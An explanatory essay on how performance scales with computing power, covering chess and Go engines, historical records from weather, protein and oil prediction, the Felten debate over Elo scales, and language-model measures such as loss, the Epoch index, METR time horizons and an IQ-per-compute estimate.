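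Jones also measured how far training can replace search during play. Ten times the training compute let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per move, and this trade-off held until the agent was hardly searching. The cheaper option depends on how many games the agent will play. Suppose training costs £1,000 and each game costs £1.50. If ten times the training cuts the cost of a game to 10p, the extra £9,000 is recovered after about 6,400 games.

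Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimates that, for programs that search a tree of moves, developers can efficiently trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, over a range of about 40-fold. The range shrinks to nothing near perfect play, where more compute of either kind can improve little.

| Program | Change in compute | Elo per doubling | Where the gain shrinks |
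|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 3 to 9 half-moves | 85 to 95 | Too few games to tell |
| Komodo | Eight doublings of thinking time | 144, falling to 51 | Throughout |
| Stockfish | Eight times a ten-second game | 131 | See next row |
| Stockfish | Eight times a one-minute game | 73 | Lower than from ten seconds |
| Hex agents | Training compute | 150 | Near perfect play |

In all these matches, a program plays a copy or close relative of itself. Researchers have long suspected that this affects the size of the gains, because the two sides have the same weaknesses and may differ only in search depth.

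### Fifty years of records

Outside games, researchers rarely have such clean experiments and have to rely on historical data. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. (Neil Thompson is an economist of computing at MIT, not the Thompson who invented Belle.) The chess data run from 1957 to 2019, and the Go data start in 1990. The weather data compare the temperature forecasts of NOAA, the American weather agency, with the power of its computers. The protein data come from CASP, a contest in which teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The oil data cover BP's exploratory offshore wells, whose sites geologists choose with the help of computer models of the rock.

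For each field, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The slope is the gain in performance from a tenfold increase in compute. They then repeated the analysis on the changes between consecutive observations, to test whether larger increases in compute went with larger increases in performance.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Gain estimated from changes | Variation explained by the line |
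|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 93 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 209 Elo | 49% |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 0.21°F less error | 94% |
| Protein structure, scored 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 7.5 points | 87% |
| Successful oil wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 22 percentage points | 85% |

At these rates, 100 more Elo takes about 2.6 times the compute in either chess or Go. Ten more points in protein prediction takes about 31 times, and cutting the error in three-day temperature forecasts by one degree Fahrenheit takes about 1,000 times. NOAA's three-day error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the agency's computers became far more powerful.

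Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for half or more of the improvement in these fields. That figure comes from the last column of the table, which measures how closely performance followed compute, not how much of the improvement compute caused. Suppose hardware becomes ten times as powerful every five years, which adds 100 Elo, and better software adds another 100 over the same period. Ratings will then rise by 200 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute will "explain" all the variation, although it caused only half the gain.

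Real records have this problem because compute grew so steadily. The calendar year alone predicts 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power. Steady growth in the number of satellites, or steady improvement in how their measurements are combined, could therefore produce much the same line. When Thompson and colleagues looked at changes instead, the effect on three-day forecasts remained, but the effects on forecasts four to seven days ahead were too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that this test is too strict, since forecasters may need years to make full use of a new computer. That is reasonable, but forecasts could also improve for other reasons during those years.

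Better methods can also attract more hardware. In 2006, Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move partly by playing out many games from it. The developers of the Go program MoGo adopted the method and, in 2008, ran it on supercomputers. On a chart of Elo against compute, the gains from both the new method and the added hardware appear as returns to hardware.

In the Stockfish tests, software improvements alone made version 15 between 555 and 661 Elo stronger than version 7 with the same thinking time, depending on the openings used. At the historical rate of 242 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power, the same improvement would have required 200 to 500 times the hardware. This is hard to reconcile with a reading of the chess data in which everything other than compute contributed only 12%.

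Thompson and colleagues have a better defence of their claim that compute causes *some* of the improvement, which is that engineers test the effect of more compute before they buy it. NOAA, for example, can take a forecast that normally runs for one hour on its computers, run it for two, and check whether the result is more accurate. Weather agencies and oil companies have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines, which they would probably not have done if the machines didn't help. Thompson and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates include the software changes needed to exploit new hardware.

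The protein and oil figures are the least reliable. Of about 200 papers from the protein contest, only five gave enough information to estimate compute, and Thompson and colleagues had to infer the figure for one of those from a different program. BP was the only one of four oil companies with usable data. The estimate for BP also implies that, with constant compute, its success rate would fall by 14 percentage points a year as the easy oil ran out, which would take even a perfect success rate to zero in just over seven years.

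The records also cannot establish the shape of the curve. Thompson and colleagues present their results as evidence that steady improvement requires exponentially more compute. They fitted a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute changes performance by a fixed amount, but a power law, in which it changes performance by a fixed *percentage*, fitted almost as well. For three-day forecasts, the straight line explains 94% of the variation and the power law 92%. Halving an error of 3 degrees would take about 35,000 times the compute under the straight line and about 300 million times under the power law. The straight line also predicts a perfect forecast after nine more tenfold increases, which is impossible because small errors in the atmosphere grow chaotically.

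### What learned methods changed

Protein prediction gives the best test of whether so much computing power was needed because of the problem itself or because of the methods people were using. Proteins are chains of small units that fold into complicated shapes, and a chain of moderate length might have 10^300 possible shapes, too many for any computer to try.

Rosetta, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, generates many candidate shapes for each protein and picks the most promising. The Rosetta team gave Thompson and colleagues results from an experiment that varied only the number of candidates. Ten times the compute raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100 for the hardest proteins, 0.8 for those of medium difficulty and 0.6 for the easiest. The paper's text puts these gains ten times higher, but the spread of scores in its table fits only the smaller figures.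 At 0.3 points for each tenfold increase, ten more points on the hardest proteins would take about 10^33 times the compute.

The line through the five contest entries is at least eight times as steep, and two of those entries are versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's learned predictor. AlphaFold doesn't search through shapes in the same way. AlphaFold 2's neural network learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two units touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close to each other. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

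No one could have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy by running Rosetta for longer, so the extreme amount of compute on Rosetta's curve was mostly due to its method. AlphaFold 2 also used far more compute than the older entries, so its success doesn't show that compute is unimportant. But the five entries can't show how much AlphaFold would have gained from more compute with its design unchanged, so the 6.7 points in the table reflect a series of inventions as much as a return to hardware. AlphaFold also depends on information that earlier scientists obtained through laboratory work, and it does worse on proteins with few known relatives.

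In weather forecasting, learned models have mainly reduced the computing power and energy needed for each forecast. A conventional model calculates how air, heat and moisture move between the cells of its grid over many short steps. A learned model is trained on decades of past weather data and predicts the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead in one step. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model, AIFS, as a regular service in February 2025. The centre reported that AIFS beat its conventional model by up to 20% on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025, NOAA introduced a learned global model that needs about 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional counterpart. NOAA said the new model was better on many measures but worse at predicting the intensity of tropical storms.

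These savings don't count all the computing involved. Training takes a lot of compute, although a weather service can spread that over thousands of forecasts. The AI models learn from a record of past weather that is partly the output of conventional models, which fill the gaps between measurements. Conventional models also help estimate the current state of the atmosphere, which both AIFS and NOAA's model use as their starting point.

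A forecasting method that does the same job with a thousandth of the compute may still need the same proportional increase in compute for each further improvement. At NOAA's historical rate, using the thousandfold saving to run more computation would improve accuracy by one degree, but only if learned models improved at that rate. Errors in the initial measurements would still grow, whichever kind of model made the forecast.

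The exponential growth in required computing thus had different sources in the three fields. Protein structures could be predicted with less computing than the older methods used. In weather forecasting, much of the computing used for each forecast was due to the method, but the atmosphere limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In games, both hand-written and learned programs have shown constant or shrinking Elo gains for each doubling of computing power, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on one method, though it may depend on the Elo scale.

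### The dispute over Elo

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten used chess to question I. J. Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. Felten argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in the designer's intelligence would bring only linear growth in the quality of its designs.

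Felten also gave a mathematical version of this argument, in which the speed at which intelligence grows is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A rise in intelligence from 10 to 1,000 would then only triple the speed. Over a long time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten said that nobody could know whether machine design works like this, but he found it very plausible.

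Some readers objected that the straight line came from the choice of scale. If a player's Elo rating is r, define the player's strength as s = 10^(r/400). The usual formula for A's expected share of the points against B then becomes

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

so a player three times as strong as the opponent scores 75%. This scale, which Felten called ExpElo, predicts exactly the same results as Elo. But a program that gains 50 Elo a year, the historical rate that Felten gave, becomes 33% stronger every year on the new scale, which is exponential growth.

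The change of scale can turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* points out that if Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, strength rises as a power of compute. The exponent is the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. For the historical chess data it is about 0.6, so ten times the compute makes a program about four times as strong. For Hex it is 1.25, so the same increase makes an agent about 18 times as strong. Strength grows in proportion to compute when each doubling adds 120 Elo. Komodo gained more than that from each of its first two doublings and less from each of the other six.

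Felten replied in Princeton CITP's next post that Elo was the natural unit. Chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the US Chess Federation's skill classes, such as expert and master, are each 200 Elo wide. This is a good reason to describe human players in Elo, but a weak reason to think that 200 Elo is the same amount of *intelligence* at every level. Officials needed classes convenient for organising tournaments, and equal steps in Elo provide those because they predict equal scores.

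For programs, even the predicted scores depend heavily on the conditions. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo from unbalanced starting positions, but by only 72 from more ordinary ones. The Stockfish project warns that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. Kai Laskos, a contributor to the TalkChess thread, noted that a program that never makes a losing move could still have a lower rating than an imperfect rival. If several moves keep a draw, perfect play doesn't require choosing the one most likely to confuse a weaker opponent.

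Part of Felten's argument holds on any scale, because the compute a program needs to score 75% against its present self is the same whether strength is measured in Elo or ExpElo. At the rates above, it needs about 6 times as much in chess and 2.4 times as much in Hex. Scoring 75% against the improved program takes another factor of 6 or 2.4, or more where returns are shrinking, so a developer who wants a series of such victories needs exponentially more compute. Felten was also right that the chess programs' output grew more slowly than their inputs. He put the growth of computing power at 60% a year, so even on the ExpElo scale, at 33% a year, chess strength grew more slowly than hardware alone.

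His conclusion about an intelligence explosion is less well supported. If intelligence grows as T × log T on one scale, it grows faster than exponentially on a scale that uses two to the power of that number. We can't say whether this counts as an explosion without choosing a unit that matters for some reason outside the mathematics. The chess data don't resolve the question, because a chess program with a higher rating doesn't design better chess programs or faster chips. The answer would depend on how quickly better machines speed up the work of building their successors.

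Felten's argument is stronger for tasks that have a natural unit, such as the share of wrong answers. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he considered an AI whose error rate falls exponentially while that of people stays the same. Suppose each right answer earns £1, each wrong one loses £9, and people are wrong 5% of the time, so they earn an average of 50p per answer. An AI that is worse than people adds nothing, because nobody has a reason to use it. If it then matches people and halves its errors every year, it earns 75p per answer after one year and 87.5p after two. It can never earn more than £1, so three-quarters of the possible gain comes within those two years.

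Felten took this levelling-off as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. A reader replied that, seen from a distance, such a curve looks like a sudden step, which could change a society greatly even if it soon levels off. Both points hold for a single task. The effect on a whole economy would depend on how many tasks reached the step at about the same time, and on whether solving some of them made others easier. Felten acknowledged that his simple model leaves out this last possibility.

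## Measured returns to computing power in language models

Felten wanted to measure progress in units that suit the task, such as the share of wrong answers. For language models, one such unit is *log-perplexity*, or loss. A developer trains a model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text, then tests it on text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

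### The scaling law

As developers use more training compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve that roughly follows the formula

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The floor is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure, for example, what name a novelist will give the next character.

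If α is 0.05, ten times the compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by 11%. Halving that part takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much, and halving it again means multiplying the compute by about a million once more.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an exponent of about 0.05 for compute in 2020, using a formula with no floor. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor of 1.69 and separate terms for model size and the amount of training text. Their exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for text, combine into about 0.15 for compute if a developer splits compute optimally between the two. At that rate, halving the loss above the floor takes only about 90 times the compute.

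Much of the difference between a million and 90 can come from the floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.69, one unit above Hoffmann's floor. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.39 if the floor is 1.69 and the exponent is 0.15, and to 2.40 if there is no floor and the exponent is 0.05. The two formulas would be hard to distinguish in an experiment over that range. But with a million times the compute, the formula with a floor predicts a loss of 1.81, and the one without predicts 1.35.

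For several years, such curves let regulators roughly predict what a new model could do from the resources that went into it, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. Such predictions have become harder because developers now improve models in ways the curves don't account for.

### Compute spent on answering

Reasoning models use extra compute each time they answer a question. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in this inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. More *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, also raised accuracy, but only half as much for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute instead of 100.

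The table extends the inference result, assuming that accuracy follows the S-shaped curve of item response theory as the logarithm of compute rises.

| Inference compute | Accuracy | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 16 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 64 to 1 |

The first two tenfold increases in computing power each add 30 percentage points to accuracy, the third adds 14 and the fourth adds 4. The gains shrink as accuracy nears 100 percent, but each tenfold increase still quadruples the odds of a correct answer.

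Retries are another way to use inference compute. If each attempt at a proof has a 5% chance of working and a computer can check the result, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one valid proof. Extra attempts help much less on tasks where nobody can recognise a good answer.

### Hardware and better methods

Researchers often combine the gains from hardware and from methods into one measure, *effective compute*. A new training method that reaches the same loss with a third of the calculations counts as tripling effective compute, even though the hardware hasn't changed.

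Hardware alone has recently been a poor guide to which model is better. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes GPT-4.5 as the last big step in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as earlier models, but OpenAI soon retired it, and developers turned to reinforcement learning. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

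Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, returned to the subject in an article in December 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives his view that better algorithms have accounted for most recent progress. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations each to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

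Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because finding better methods takes many experiments. A company that doubled its hardware and used all the new machines for experiments might train its next model with no more compute than the last. The whole improvement would then seem to come from better methods, even though the company had needed the extra hardware to find them.

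Epoch AI statistically separates the effect of software from that of computing power by comparing models' capability scores with their training compute. If a 2026 model matches a 2024 model with a tenth of the training compute, for instance, efficiency has risen about 3.2-fold a year. But this calculation counts every gain that doesn't come from a larger training run as "software", including gains from better data and from what the developer learned in earlier experiments.

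METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used unusual access to examine Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

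In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, its speed-up was a one-time change and needn't lead to further acceleration.

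### Scoring models without tasks

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity as a shared benchmark for general intelligence and published OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 reduced uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

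A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability because loss is an average over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token proof depends on one crucial token. If a model's probability of getting that token right rises from 1% to 90%, its average loss on the proof falls by only 0.0045. Making every token about 0.45% more probable would reduce the loss by the same amount, but the model's chance of getting the crucial token right would still be about 1%.

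Pachocki expects further new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but doubts that it proves lower loss caused them, since many things about the models were improving at once.

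The unknown floor makes the size of each step hard to interpret. Between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematical results, log-perplexity fell from 0.91 to 0.76. That removed 16% of the avoidable loss if the floor is zero, and 48% if it is 0.60. With an exponent of 0.05, the same fall would be equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 37 in the first case and by more than 500,000 in the second. Pachocki accepts that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

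Ranking models by log-perplexity also involves a choice of tasks, even though the models only predict text. Predicting each token is a small task, and the choice of text determines how much weight each kind of task gets. Suppose model P has a loss of 0.8 on code and 2.4 on prose, while model Q has 0.9 on code and 2.2 on prose. Q has the lower average loss on a test that is half code, but P does once code makes up more than two-thirds of the test.

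Pachocki tests models on OpenAI's own unpublished code because those are the results OpenAI relies on most today. He notes that this would be a poor way to judge GPT-2 or GPT-3, given their training data. The choice makes sense for a company that wants models to write its software, but a publisher or a hospital might choose other text and rank the models differently.

Losses per token are also hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one model divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models because it divided text into tokens the same way and had permission to use the same test. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.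 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring loss per byte of text in future. That would remove the effect of different tokens, though results would still depend on which text was used.

The speed of recent progress is also disputed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term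 research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

### What the loss leaves out

Pachocki concedes that reasoning can greatly increase a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) raised this as his first objection to using loss as a limit on AI development. His comparison uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

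| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Over longer periods, though, the two measures move together, as the last row suggests.

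Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in 2023, and Fable 5.2 had 0.237 in late 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that these numbers are lower than OpenAI's because Anthropic uses different data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. More recently, Fable 5.1 lowered the loss by 0.002 from Fable 5 and added 4.7 points to the index. Fable 5.2 then lowered the loss by 0.011, more than five times as much, and added 4.8 points.

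Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate loss once it is used as a limit. A developer could change how training ends so that the loss looks worse, with little effect on the finished product. Customers don't choose a model for its loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look weak on useful tasks, however, would mean either selling a worse product or lying about it. Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

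These objections apply more to using loss as a regulatory limit than to using it as a scientific measure. Kaplan himself values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But his figures show that finished models can't be ranked by loss alone. To fix this, he proposes adding an index of task scores and direct tests of dangerous abilities, which again requires choosing tasks, something log-perplexity seemed to avoid.

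### A straight line and an exponential curve

The two best-known charts of AI progress both use finished models, but they give very different impressions of its speed. On Epoch AI's index, capability rises roughly in a straight line, with one change of slope. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The time horizons on METR's chart rise exponentially.

To estimate time horizons, METR records how long skilled people take on each task in a suite of mostly software problems, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It fits the formula

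chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time people take, h is the model's horizon, β sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks, and σ is the S-shaped function that the Epoch index also uses. A model succeeds half the time when t equals h.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon grew 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the Epoch index rose from 126 to 150.

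By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because estimating a model's limit requires enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged suite had relatively few such tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, with horizons on the original chart doubling every four months. Progress was weaker on tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

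The critic who questioned the acceleration in the Epoch index also argues that the straight line and the exponential curve show much the same data in different units. METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. METR tests every model on the whole suite, so a model's total score almost determines its estimated horizon. In METR's data, the horizon doubles with about every 6 percentage points of score. Three models that scored 50%, 56% and 62% might therefore have horizons of one, two and four hours.

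The logarithm of the horizon also correlates well with the Epoch index, which draws on many other benchmarks, so the connection isn't limited to METR's tasks. But the relationship isn't exactly linear. If it were, both measures would have accelerated by the same proportion, whereas Epoch AI puts the 2024 acceleration at 90% for its index and 40% for METR's horizons. The earlier estimate that the doubling time fell from seven months to four implies a 75% acceleration for the horizons, which is closer to the index's 90%.

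### Is time the real unit?

The case for taking time horizons at face value is that time has a true zero and means the same thing outside the test. Two hours are twice as long as one, and employers pay for labour by the hour. On this view, METR's curve is exponential because AI's usefulness is growing exponentially, and a percentage score hides that growth. People may underestimate the growth, just as a sound has to carry many times the energy before it seems twice as loud.

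The critic replies that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty. A schoolchild needs a few seconds for a multiplication that an adult recalls instantly. Someone without a mathematics degree might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an afternoon, but few people would call the student hundreds of times as intelligent. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, steady progress in ability produces exponential growth in time horizons.

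METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If equal differences in minutes were equal differences in capability, the step between these two versions would, oddly, be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. The estimates are noisy, but even for the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time, the step was about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

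The number of hours also depends on which people METR times. Its own engineers completed some tasks about ten times as fast as the workers it had hired to set the standard. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but horizons would still double every four months. If the experts' advantage grew with difficulty, so that their time only doubled whenever the hired workers' time quadrupled, growth would still be exponential, but horizons would double every eight months.

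The length of task a model can handle also depends on how reliable it needs to be. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 4 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks. Even if all the horizons doubled at the same rate, an employer who needs 99% reliability could still be years behind one who can tolerate frequent failures.

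Results from ordinary work support some caution. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. The critic notes that while horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went only from finding a 20% loss of productivity to finding a 20% gain, with many caveats. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

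Hours are still a good unit for deciding which jobs to give an AI, provided that the measured tasks resemble those jobs. They are a poor unit for intelligence in general, because the measurement doesn't show that a task twice as long takes twice as much intelligence. Equal intervals on the Epoch index are no better justified as equal differences in intelligence, because the spacing comes from an assumed S-shaped curve.

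### Fifty IQ points for ten times the compute

One way to look for equal intervals is to use the human IQ scale. In a 2026 estimate based on comparing the widths of two curves, ten times the effective training compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

On a typical benchmark, AI models go from about 10% to about 90% correct answers in roughly a year, and the author estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. On IQ tests built with item response theory, a person's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from about 10% to 90% as IQ rises by about 50 points. Equating these two improvements makes a tenfold increase in effective compute worth 50 IQ points. On this scale, doubling hardware every two years adds only 7 or 8 points a year.

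An IQ of 1000 would be 900 points above the human average, so reaching it would take 10^18 times the effective compute of an average mind, or 18 tenfold increases. The author expects about five of these to come from more efficient chips before ordinary computing reaches physical limits on heat, and perhaps five more from better algorithms, which leaves a shortfall of eight. On this estimate, an AI of the early 2030s might have an IQ of 300 to 500, unless AI greatly speeds up its own development or the growth of the economy.

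The author calls the figure of 50 rough and gives a range of 25 to 100. Reaching an IQ of 1000 would take 36 tenfold increases at 25 points each but only nine at 100 points each, in which case the ten from chips and algorithms would be enough.

One project that gave IQ tests to AI models measured a rise of only 15 to 20 points a year, which would make the climb even longer. The author treats this rate as a lower bound, because AI models find some questions much easier than people do and others much harder. This unevenness spreads their progress over a longer period, but it also undermines the idea that one number can describe both people and models.

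The derivation's central weakness is that the width of a benchmark's curve depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty, as well as on how quickly models improve. As one reader objected, designers make benchmarks hard enough that models won't reach the top too soon, so the curves might look similar however fast AI was improving. The estimate also compares whole benchmarks for models with single questions for people. A fairer test would give people and models the same unpublished questions and compare the widths question by question. The author proposes this experiment and knows of nobody who has done it properly.

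Differences in computing power also don't seem to explain why some people are more intelligent than others. At 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, someone with an IQ of 145 would have 63 times the effective compute of someone with an IQ of 55, but human brains vary far less than that in size and energy use. The author suggests that some brains use their resources more efficiently or devote more of them to abstract thought. Either is possible, but nobody can measure a person's effective compute independently, so human data can't confirm the 50-point figure.

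Extending the IQ scale to 1000 raises a separate problem, because traditional IQ scores are ranks. An IQ of 115 means doing better than about 84% of people, and test designers set the scores to form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that curve, only one person in about 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and fewer people than that are alive. An IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, or one person in about 10^784, so no population could be large enough to give the score a meaning.

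Tests based on item response theory can in principle measure higher ability by using harder questions. The author points out that the two kinds of scale agree closely between IQ 70 and about 145, and that good data run out above that. This agreement is useful evidence within that range, but it can't establish what a 50-point step would mean at 500. To establish that, someone would first have to write questions that hard and find contestants who sometimes got them right.

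Even if the exchange rate held, more compute could still make a substantial practical difference. The author compares IQ differences to Elo differences and expects a mind 100 IQ points ahead to beat its rival reliably in any contest complex enough to reward intelligence. Under the central estimate, that lead takes 100 times the effective compute, or about two years of progress at the assumed rate. As with Elo, the slow climb in IQ would also be exponential growth if measured on another scale, such as 10^(IQ/50).

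## How rankings change with the time and hardware each contestant gets

Some agents gain more from extra compute than others, so a ranking made at one budget can reverse at another. An exchange rate between compute and IQ ignores this because it assumes that extra compute helps every mind equally. Suppose that on some suite, agent Quick scores 50 + 5x and agent Steady scores 30 + 15x, where x is the base-10 logarithm of the budget. Quick then ranks higher at budgets below 100, and Steady ranks higher above that.

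| Budget | Quick | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 55 | 45 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 90 |

Quick leads until the budget reaches 100 units, and Steady leads after that. A score therefore describes an agent at a particular budget, and which agent is better depends on the budget. Averaging the scores still requires the examiner to choose which budgets to include. The two agents tie at an average of 60 across all five budgets, but Quick leads by 57.5 to 52.5 if the examiner leaves out the largest.

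The ranking also depends on whether the budget is measured in compute or money. If a unit of compute costs Steady ten times as much as it costs Quick, equal spending gives Steady a tenth of the compute. Steady then takes the lead only when each agent has enough money to buy about 3,200 units at Quick's price.

*RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on the same research-engineering tasks at time limits of 2, 8 and 32 hours, and which group did better depended on the limit. METR (2026) has since proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

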